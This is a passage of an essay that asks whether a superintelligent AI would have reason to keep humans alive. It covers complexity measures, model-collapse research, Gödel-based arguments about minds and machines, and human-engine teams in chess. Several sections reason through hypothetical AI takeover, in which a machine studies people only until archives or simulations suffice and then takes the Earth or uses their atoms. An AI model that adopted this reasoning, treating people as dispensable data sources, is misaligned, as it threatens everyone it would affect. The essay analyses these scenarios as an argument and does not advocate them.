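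One measure they discuss, called sophistication, counts only the pattern in a string. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists a set in which the string is a typical member. For coin tosses, the set can be all strings of that length, which a tiny program can list, so their sophistication is close to zero. *Meaningful Information* makes the same point about strings of maximal Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues propose a related measure for observers with limited computing power. Pictures of animals contain a lot for such an observer to learn. Shuffling the pixels makes the pictures harder to predict but leaves almost nothing to learn from them.

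The argument in *AI Needs Us?* leads to a dilemma. The part of human life that no program can compress has no patterns, so a machine can learn nothing from it. Schmidhuber, who thinks machines will find people interesting, calls a screen of white noise boring for the same reason. The rest of human life does have patterns, but a machine that has learned them can retain them after the people are gone.

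The best repair is probably that people keep producing new patterns, such as new sciences and new slang, so the machine never finishes learning. This may well be true, but it depends on how fast people produce patterns and how fast machines learn them, not on incompressibility. Another repair would use what Aaronson and colleagues call logical depth, the time that the shortest program takes to run. Something that a short program can produce may still require an immense computation, and the products of evolution may be like this. A machine would be foolish to destroy something so hard to recreate. However, this is as good a reason for keeping records and frozen cells as for keeping a population.

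### Digits of pi, and things built to be interesting

One reader of *AI Needs Us?* pointed out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them. By the essay's reasoning, a machine devoted to learning should build ever larger computers to do this, and could make them from the atoms in people's bodies. The essayist replied that a superintelligence must value learning about increasingly complex things, and would therefore prefer humanity to pi. Pi does have a low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program can print any number of its digits. But random static is more complex than humanity by the same measure, so a machine that always prefers the more complex thing should prefer static to humanity.

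Another commenter argued that the most interesting things are those made to be interesting. Nothing as capable as a superintelligence designed humanity for that purpose, the commenter reasoned, so a superintelligence could presumably design something better. A third thought that a machine would need some real people to check its simulations against, but only until the simulations were accurate. The essayist doubted that they could ever become accurate without humanity there to observe.

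A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* raised a similar challenge, asking how likely it was that happy people, left alone, would be the best possible source of novelty. The commenter suggested that the machine might do better with people in servitude, a more compliant engineered species or some chaotic mechanism. The essayist replied that interference contaminates the data, much as a language model's output contaminates the training data of its successors. This reply is somewhat persuasive if the machine wants to know how people behave when nobody interferes. But scientists often learn about things by interfering with them, and a machine preparing for a contest with an alien rival might want to see how people behave under many conditions, including terrible ones.

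The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the general case against these arguments in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they argue that even if a diversity of perspectives is always helpful, a superintelligence could get it by designing a wide range of AI minds, which could differ from one another far more than people do and use much less energy.

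*Taking the AI's Perspective* describes a more specific objection that Yudkowsky put to Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009. A machine that wants simple explanations for what it observes could build devices that produce complicated output from a simple seed and then reveal the seed. A device that stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits would save the machine 999,744 bits each time, provided it already knew how the device worked. It could do this millions of times a second, which no conversation with a person could match. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* applies the same reasoning to xAI's plan. A machine that loved symmetry might admire people's matching left and right sides, but it could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical.

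The seed devices are a good objection to Schmidhuber's proposal but a weak one to the complexity-preservation essay. A machine that seeks knowledge for its own sake can satisfy its curiosity with puzzles it sets itself. The paperclip maker wants knowledge in order to beat a rival, and it would learn nothing about rivals from revealed seeds. It will still stop studying people once it expects to gain less from doing so than it gives up by leaving them the Earth.

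Varied AI minds could replace people as a source of different opinions, but they could not supply facts that none of them had observed. A thousand very different minds that had all read the same library might have a thousand ideas about what lives at the bottom of an unexplored lake. One of them would still have to explore the lake to find out what is there.

### Learning without new data

The complexity-preservation essay gives self-play in chess as an example of a simulation that teaches a machine nothing new. This is a strange choice, because self-play made the program AlphaZero better at chess than any person. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which started from the rules and used no human games. The strategies it discovered take up megabytes in its network.

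Classical theory seems to support the essay, but it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A fixed calculation cannot add more than a small constant to the Kolmogorov complexity of its input, so everything AlphaZero discovered was already implicit in the rules and the learning program. A real machine has limited computing power, so for it, knowing the rules of chess is very different from knowing how to play well.

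Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of cells that are each either on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under a second, they made no progress because the results looked random. Under a third, they kept improving as training went on. All three rules are extremely short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only the third produced many learnable patterns.

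Something similar is possible in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Developers can let a model make many attempts and reward it for the ones that succeed, without needing a person to write the answers.

The essay is right that a machine cannot work out what the world contains by calculation alone. For example, it could not learn the melting point of a new alloy through any amount of self-play. It would need a sample and a thermometer, but it could take the measurement itself.

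### Models trained on their own output

Some direct evidence suggests that AI systems deteriorate without outside data. In model collapse, models lose variety as developers train each generation on the output of earlier ones.

If a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve and keeps repeating this, the expected variance, a measure of spread, shrinks each round. The usual way to fit the curve, maximum likelihood, sets its variance to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is slightly too low on average, because a sample's own mean is closer to the sample than the true mean is. With 100 numbers, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. If the first curve has a variance of 1, the expected variance is about 0.37 after 100 rounds and about 0.0066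 after 500.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias but does not prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. The expected variance stays at 1 only because a few runs end up with very large variances. A typical run loses more than 99 percent of its variance within 500 rounds.

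Now suppose that 10 of the 100 numbers in each round come from the original distribution. With maximum likelihood, the results are as follows:

| Numbers used in each round | Expected variance in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100 from the latest model | 0 |
| 90 from the latest model, plus the same 10 stored originals every time | 86 percent of the original |
| 90 from the latest model, plus 10 fresh originals | 95 percent of the original |

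Fresh data are better, but most of the benefit comes from having any real data. The figure for stored data depends on which ten numbers were kept and would rise with a larger store.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the experiment with text. They took a small language model made by Meta, trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and trained the next model on those continuations. Rare material disappears first. If one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease and the model writes a thousand new ones, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will mention it, in which case the next model cannot learn about it from them. Later models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some errors it would never have produced. When the team kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each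 generation, performance fell only slightly. They concluded that data about genuine human interactions with AI systems would become increasingly valuable.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, the models got worse. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, later models did as well as the first or better. They got similar results with the shapes of drug molecules. With pictures of faces, adding to the old data greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

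They explain the difference mathematically for a simple kind of model that fits straight lines to data. If new data replace old, each round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, each new round makes up a smaller share of the whole, so the added errors shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. Those models had learned from people, so people contributed indirectly, but the later models stayed stable without any new human writing.

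### The dispute since 2024

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they mean different things by it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues think ordinary practice avoids the worst outcomes, but they take the loss of rare material seriously.

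According to Xie and Hu's review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, even a small share of such data can start it, and recovery is nearly impossible. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites conflicting work on whether accumulating data prevents collapse or only delays it.

Theory suggests that both can happen. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a series of models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero. It also constructs cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the type of model behind many image generators. One of its examples drifts steadily away from the truth with 10 percent fresh data in each round. The bell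 curve above stayed stable with the same share, so there is no single safe percentage. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists what earlier work found to matter, including how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the training set grows.

Training on generated data can even produce structure. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive learners settle on structured data instead of degrading, although the networks are much simpler than those used in practice.

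However, avoiding collapse is a low standard. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter one, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. A model could remain stable without real data and still fail this test, in which case real data would be worth obtaining.

### Do language models all write alike?

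Human writing might also be valuable because it is more varied than text from language models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested language models on open-ended requests and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave similar answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same general pattern in 23 models and 13 languages. The pattern's strength depended much more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language such as grammar.

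This is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's reply, since the many AI minds people have already built seem rather alike. But their reply is about minds that a superintelligence would design to be different, and companies today have little reason to design such minds.

The evidence of sameness is also weaker than it first appeared. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The study had reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters, but several kinds of analysis contradicted this. It had also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, and two poems about the sea will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some of the effect remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. But they found that changing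 the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so at least part of the variety that seems to be missing is still in the models.

### Living people, stored text or the world itself

An archive is enough to protect a model from much of the damage. It is also large. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). People could add to it quickly. If eight billion people each spoke or wrote 10,000 words a day, they would produce 80 trillion words daily, several times as much as Llama 3's training data. Most of this would be repetition, but some would be new.

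A model trained only on archived text will not know about a new disease or a bridge that fell down last week. Today people report most such events, so AI companies have good reason to want fresh human writing. But the information in a report about a bridge comes from the bridge, and a camera could supply it. Human writing is irreplaceable only when the subject is people, for example what they currently want, or what a joke means to those who tell it. A machine that serves people, sells to them or fears them needs to know such things only while people exist, so this need gives it no reason to keep them in existence.

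The strongest remaining argument for keeping people is scientific. Humanity is the only technological civilisation anyone has observed, and a machine that expected to meet others might want to study it for a very long time. Living people could answer new questions that the compilers of an archive had not thought to cover. A few thousand people on a reserve might be enough, however, since the other eight billion would mostly provide more of the same data.

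## Is human thought non-linear in a way that machines cannot copy?

People who call human thought "non-linear" may mean any of four things. In mathematics, a non-linear function is one whose output isn't proportional to its input. In physics, the word often refers to chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. In everyday speech, a non-linear thinker jumps between ideas without working through the steps. And some philosophers and mathematicians believe that no algorithm, or fixed list of instructions, could reproduce human thought.

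Ordinary computers can calculate non-linear functions and run chaotic programs. Experiments can test whether they make good leaps of thought. Only the claim that human thought does something no algorithm can do would, if true, mean that people have an ability no computer could ever have.

### Non-linear functions and chaos

In a shop with no discounts, the bill is linear. Doubling the shopping doubles the bill, and two baskets cost the same together as separately. A "three for the price of two" offer makes the bill non-linear.

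Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, would be very weak if they were linear. A network passes numbers through a series of layers, and a linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights, *W*. Two linear layers in a row give W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, so a single layer with the weights W₂W₁ could replace them. The same step reduces any number of linear layers to one.

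A single linear layer cannot even compute "exclusive-or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. For any linear function, even with a constant added, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For exclusive-or, those sums are 0 and 2.

Engineers therefore put a non-linear step between the layers. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Two ReLU units are enough for exclusive-or:

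y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If both inputs are 0, the result is 0 − 0 = 0. If one input is 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If both are 1, the result is 2 − 2 = 0.

Chaos is just as easy to program. One chaotic program takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. If two runs start with slightly different numbers, the gap between their results doubles on average at each step until it is about as wide as the whole range. A difference in the fifteenth decimal place takes roughly 50 steps to grow this large, because 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵.

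The brain may well be chaotic too, but a chaotic system can still be deterministic. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that this is the traditional reason for rejecting the idea that chaos in the brain explains free will.

### Leaps between ideas

Psychologists can test associative leaps. One kind of test gives people three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a word that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Another asks for unusual uses for a brick. A fair test has to measure both how far apart the ideas are and how good the result is, because a program could score well on distance alone by picking words at random. The judges should not know which answers came from a machine.

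The evidence that language models all write alike is disputed. Even if it is right, it shows a shortcoming of current models and doesn't show that machines cannot make associative leaps.

If intuition means reaching a judgement without being able to state the steps, neural networks arguably have it already. A network can label a photograph after millions of multiplications without giving a reason. *Intuition in the Age of AI*, an essay from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes the pattern recognition in large models as so dense that it can feel intuitive.

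A bolder claim is that human creativity has a quality no formal process could produce. Some popular versions borrow from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who called time as people live through it "duration". According to Aeon's *Who really won when Bergson and Einstein debated time*, he insisted that duration cannot be measured. In the popular argument, a jazz player's memories and present sensations merge into an indivisible whole, and the resulting solo is unpredictable in a way that no combination of separate data could match.

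Even if Bergson was right about experience, a solo consists of notes, and anyone can record those. If duration affects the notes, listeners who don't know who is playing should be able to hear the difference. If it doesn't, a machine that wanted the music could make its own. The argument would work only if the machine valued the player's experience for its own sake, and defenders of the argument would have to explain why it would.

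AI systems have written some of this literature. In *Why AI Needs Us*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly presents an essay that he asked the chatbot Claude to write from its own point of view. One of the essay's titles is "A Conversation About What I Lack". The essay is poor evidence of what machines lack, since a chatbot can argue either side of most questions.

### Turing on intuition and ingenuity

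Mathematical logic offers a much more exact argument. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition means making spontaneous judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning. For example, someone may judge without proof that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. A detailed proof of this also relies on intuitive judgements, but they are harder to doubt. Ingenuity means arranging statements and diagrams so that each intuitive step leaves as little room for doubt as possible.

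A formal system reduces the need for intuition. It has a fixed list of axioms, or starting assumptions, and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, so checking a proof is mechanical. Some people had hoped to find a system that covered all of mathematics. Ingenuity would still help in choosing the steps of a proof, but it isn't strictly necessary. Turing wrote that "ingenuity is replaced by patience", because a machine can list every possible proof until it reaches one that proves the theorem in question.

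In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel ended the hope of a formal system that needed no intuition at all. Turing therefore looked for systems that combined mechanical steps with intuitive ones. He wanted them to make clear which steps were intuitive and to put as little strain on intuition as possible.

Turing did not conclude from this that machines and people would always need to divide the work between them. In a 1951 radio address, which Aaronson quotes, he defended the possibility of human-level AI.

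### From Gödel's theorem to Lucas's argument

Gödel showed how to construct, for a formal system S that includes ordinary arithmetic, a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "S has no proof of G". If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. That would contradict G, so S would be inconsistent, meaning that it proves both a statement and its opposite. So if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

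Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, built an argument against mechanical minds on this theorem:

1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and starting assumptions. Somebody with enough time and paper could write them down as rules and axioms, so the statements that the machine produces as true are the theorems of some formal system.
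2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same goes for any other machine.

Lucas anticipated several replies to his argument. Engineers could give the machine its Gödel sentence as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a new Gödel sentence. They could add a routine that produces an endless series of Gödel sentences, but the routine would have to follow some finite rule, so the machine would still have a Gödel sentence that the routine never reached. Random choices would not help either. If the machine chooses only among valid steps, it stays within a formal system, and if it can choose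 invalid ones, it will "prove" falsehoods.

Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are superior. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name a particular machine and he then finds something it cannot do.

### The consistency objection

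The third step of the argument, in which a person sees that the Gödel sentence is true, requires the person to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. A person may reasonably claim to know that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but this is much harder to know about a system complicated enough to model a human mind.

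According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared. If people are consistent machines, Gödel's second result implies that they cannot prove their own consistency. Lucas answered that people can argue informally for their consistency and have to assume it to think at all. But having to assume that they are consistent does not make them so.

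Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas's argument does not apply to it. Lucas replied that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This is a fair answer to the crudest version of the suggestion, but the contradiction might be somewhere nobody has looked. Lucas acknowledged this when he mentioned that common-sense ideas about sets had turned out to be inconsistent. There are also logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and a machine that used one could be as selective as a person.

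Paul Benacerraf raised a different objection in 1967, that nobody can construct a system's Gödel sentence without understanding the system well. If the human mind runs a program, that program may be too complex for any human to understand. Lucas's argument, then, shows at most that people either are not machines or are machines that cannot understand their own program. Lucas thought that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the Gödel sentence.

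Gödel had reached a similar conclusion in 1951, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

The philosopher C. Whiteley thought Lucas's whole argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His reply, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), appeared a year after Lucas's paper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except him can say so. It seems that people, like machines, can be unable to assert some truths consistently.

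### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two separate arguments in the later one, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and thought that the second was much more interesting although most people had ignored it. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to his critics:

1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use. Call this assumption "I am F".
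2. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof. So if I am F, then F must be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The system F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F", must be sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just deduced that sentence from the assumption "I am F". Since F′ contains all my methods as well as the assumption, it should be able to do the same.
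5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same reasoning rules out every other formal system.

This improves on Lucas's version because the soundness of F follows from people's trust in their own methods, so nobody has to inspect F to certify that it is consistent.

Chalmers thought this trust was the weak point. He argued that if a thinker claims to know that its own reasoning is sound, that claim alone leads to a contradiction, even if the thinker isn't a computer. If so, the contradiction in the last step shows nothing about machines. Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if the thinker may make claims of any kind. He restricted his argument to claims that a particular computation will never stop, and described a system that judges all such claims correctly and trusts itself without paradox. But no computer could run that system, and it shows only that this kind of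 self-trust is coherent, not that people are entitled to it.

Mathematicians also make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error for 11 years. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this case against Penrose, who answered that such errors can be corrected and that his argument is about an ideal of mathematical understanding. Penrose granted that real mathematicians, even as a community, may fall well short of this ideal, and that it might not seem unreasonable to suppose that they are computational even though the ideal is not. But he asked how merely computational beings could strive towards such an ideal and get close to it.

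His question is a good one, but the concession matters more here. If real mathematicians may be fallible computers that correct their errors, a machine could work the same way and do whatever they do.

Penrose also accepted that it was logically possible that people follow a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound, but he found this far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to deal with subtle mathematics that played no part in our ancestors' survival. He doubted that natural selection would have produced it, and thought selection was more likely to have favoured a general capacity for understanding.

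This possibility seems less far-fetched now that developers routinely train networks that nobody fully understands. Even with access to all the numbers in such a network, nobody can certify that it will assert only truths. Penrose remarked that none of his critics had disputed his more modest conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". As far as anyone can tell, a neural network that does mathematics does not use one either.

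Penrose proposed that brains could go beyond computation by exploiting undiscovered physics through microtubules, small structures in cells. Aaronson considers this very unlikely. Calculations nearly rule out the necessary quantum states lasting long enough in a warm, wet brain, and microtubules are also common in other kinds of cells. Even if Penrose were right, engineers could try to build devices that used the same physics, or use living neurons.

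Lucas accepted that a machine might become so complex that it could answer Gödel questions, but said that it would then no longer count as a machine. He thought its builders would have created a mind, much as parents do. A superintelligence could be a manufactured mind of this kind, and it would then be able to answer Gödel questions.

### Unpredictable in principle

Without using Gödel's theorem, Aaronson asks whether anyone could ever predict a particular person as well as physicists predict a radioactive atom. Physicists cannot say when the atom will decay, but they know the exact probabilities. Aaronson is interested in a deeper kind of unpredictability, called Knightian uncertainty, in which even the probabilities are unknown.

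Aaronson's proposal relies on the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Some qubits, which he calls "freebits", might have survived from the beginning of the universe without encountering anything that would have let an observer work out their probabilities. If a freebit reached a brain, a scanner could not read it without disturbing it.

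Chaos could amplify a tiny event in the brain. A single photon might disturb an electron, which shifts a few molecules beside a channel in a neuron's wall. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and the person makes a different decision. Aaronson suggests that this whole process could take about 30 seconds.

The weather is chaotic too, but Aaronson argues that an ideal forecast could probably still give the right odds. Suppose such a forecast gives Shanghai a 23 percent chance of a thunderstorm on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23 percent, which already averages over countless small disturbances. A brain may be different, because a neuron close to its firing threshold can turn a tiny change into a large one, and one bad decision can affect the rest of a person's life.

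Aaronson is sceptical of his own proposal and says evidence could refute it. If physicists traced every relevant quantum state back to a source whose probabilities they could measure, that would show there are no freebits.

In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, a computer converses as well as a person and settles close decisions by the movements of a gerbil in a box. If brains contain freebits, the combined system has both human-level intelligence and Knightian uncertainty, but loses the uncertainty when somebody disconnects the gerbil. It seems absurd that a gerbil could give the computer a kind of freedom. Aaronson answers that the gerbil is easy to detach, whereas it may be impossible to separate the noise in a brain from its thinking without destroying the person.

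That may be a good answer for a theory of freedom, but it doesn't support the hope that machines would keep people as a source of freebits, because machines could get them from a gerbil instead. It is also unclear what a machine would use freebits for, since ordinary quantum randomness is enough for encryption keys and games such as matching pennies.

The proposal also sets no limit on what machines can do. Aaronson sees no barrier to a computer that passes for human, and thinks a digital imitation of a particular person might fool close friends and relatives for decades.

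### What would a machine do with its Gödel sentence?

Even if Lucas was right, a machine might have no use for the ability he described. He called the question that defeats the machine "rather niggling", and even trivial, since a minor difference was enough for his purpose. Being able to recognize the truth of a statement about its own unprovability would not obviously help a machine cure a disease or build a starship.

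The best argument for such a need is that a machine's Gödel sentence is true exactly when its system of reasoning is consistent, and consistency might matter a great deal, especially before the machine builds a successor that reasons in the same way. But a person could vouch for the system's consistency only after understanding all of it, and Benacerraf's objection applies with even more force to a superintelligence than to a human mind. It would be easier to use another machine with stronger axioms, which might be able to prove the first one consistent. The stronger axioms would be open to doubt, as a person's word would be. Lucas accepted that a second machine could supply the answer that the first could not.

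In a footnote to his 1938 paper, Turing mentioned another faculty, the ability to distinguish interesting topics from others, which he called most important but set aside. A machine that could prove any theorem it chose might still benefit from advice about which ones to try, but Gödel's theorem does not imply that the advice has to come from a person.

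## Does human intuition still improve a machine's answers?

Researchers can test whether intuition helps without agreeing on what it is, by comparing a machine working alone with a team of the machine and a person. Many studies instead compare the team with a person working alone. These can show that the machine helps the person, but the argument for keeping people depends on whether the person improves the machine's answers.

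### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose a machine gets 95 percent of yes-or-no questions right and a person gets 80 percent right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the machine is. On average, 100 questions divide as follows:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 76 | 19 |
| Machine wrong | 4 | 1 |

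The person and the machine disagree on 23 questions, and the machine is right on 19 of these, or about 83 percent. A team that always sides with the person gets 80 questions right, and one that always sides with the machine gets 95. A team that could always tell who was right would get 99, missing only the question that both got wrong.

So the person can still help despite being much worse than the machine, but it is hard to tell which four of the 23 disagreements the person is right about. Suppose the person has the final say and correctly overrules the machine on three of those four. If the person also wrongly overrules it on two of the other 19, the team gets 96 right, one more than the machine alone. If the person wrongly overrules it on four, the team gets 94, one fewer than the machine alone. To break even, the person must be 4.75 times (19/4) as likely to overrule the machine in a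 disagreement where it is wrong as in one where it is right.

This gets harder as the machine improves. The table shows what happens if the person stays at 80 percent:

| Machine alone | Best possible team | Largest possible gain | Ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 16 points | 1 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points | about 5 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 points | about 25 |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.08 points | about 250 |

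In the last row, even a team that always knew whom to believe would avoid only one error in 1,250 questions.

How much the person adds depends heavily on the assumption that their errors are independent of the machine's. If both get the same questions wrong, the person adds nothing. If the person is right on every question the machine gets wrong, a team that chooses perfectly between their answers gets everything right. A mediocre adviser can therefore be valuable if they make different mistakes from the machine, which is probably the best theoretical case for human intuition.

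The machine, rather than the person, could also decide when to use the person's advice. Suppose it can accurately estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right, and the person is right 80 percent of the time at every level of difficulty. When the person disagrees, the machine should change its answer only if that answer was less than 80 percent likely to be right. Asking people would take time, but following this rule would not reduce the machine's accuracy on average. So if people make a machine's answers worse in an experiment, they may be bad at deciding when to overrule it, and their opinions may still contain some information.

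### Amateurs with three computers

Chess is the usual example of a successful human-AI team. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player consults a program during the game. People came to call such a partnership a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature. "Freestyle" tournaments went further and let entrants use any help they liked.

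ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) describes the most famous result. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, entered with three computers. Their chess ratings were 1685 and 1398, which are modest even for club players. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster who had his own computers and a colleague rated above 2600. They also finished ahead of Hydra, a powerful chess machine.

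The result alone does not show what the two amateurs contributed. The web usability expert Jakob Nielsen thinks they contributed nothing. In *When Humans Add Negative Value* (2025), he claims that they always played the move their chess program recommended, without any human analysis. But that is not how they played, according to their own account in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005).

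They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, taken from their own experience or from a consensus of the programs. Each of them then explored different continuations, and they compared the evaluations of two main programs, Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each program evaluated particular kinds of position. They also believed they could see past the programs' "horizon", the depth at which a program stops calculating. For their win against Dobrov, they used an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of computer games. On move 23, almost every program rated a quiet pawn move best. They moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

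They were willing to reject the programs' first choice, but a win doesn't prove that the queen move was better than the pawn move.

### When the engines caught up

In later tournaments, programs playing alone did well but did not dominate. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports a victory for a team using Hydra. The program Rybka came third playing alone, one place behind its author, Vasik Rajlich, who played with its help.

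In June 2007 a 32-processor computer called Mission Control played on its own and came first of 112 entrants in the main event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). This qualified it for the final, where it came only sixth of ten. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Rajlich won the final with his wife Iweta, an International Master and an expert on one of the main openings.

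Ten years later, the balance had probably shifted. An unassisted engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, an entrant posting as Ozymandias put the draw rate at 89 percent and described most of the blunders as mouse slips. The comparison was not clean, however, because some of the weakest entrants played most of their games as centaurs, and entrants differed in their hardware and prepared openings.

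Correspondence chess gives people a better chance to contribute, because players have days to think about each move. Its international federation allows them to use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how the game has changed. Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. He needed only two more wins than losses to win the 32nd world championship, shortly before he wrote the paper, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

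As late as 2017, Edwards could find moves that engines missed. In a game that year against the Russian correspondence champion, he moved his bishop on move 12 in a position where Black seemed to win a piece by force. A program searching to a shallow depth would reject the move, because its point becomes clear only four moves later, when White sacrifices the bishop. Edwards called the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month later Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position and played a different move.

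The engines that Edwards had outsmarted relied on brute calculation. Newer ones judge positions with neural networks, and he thinks people's main remaining hope is long manoeuvring in positions with a fixed pawn structure. He tried this in the world final. He spent 37 moves provoking his opponent into advancing one pawn, and believed he could force a further advance. But this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

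Some players still believe that people help chess engines. A contributor to the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* argues that people can search opening books for errors and steer opponents into them, and can compare several engines whose weaknesses they know. A tournament player quoted in ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* calls the centaur, a human playing with an engine, the strongest chess player on the planet, and thinks AlphaZero would have struggled to win even one game against one. This may be true, but any two near-perfect players would struggle to beat each other, with or without human help.

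Because so many chess games between strong players end in draws, it is hard to say exactly when people stopped helping engines. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, the result doesn't show which player was slightly better. A fair test would play hundreds of games between an engine and the same engine with a human partner, on identical hardware and from difficult starting positions.

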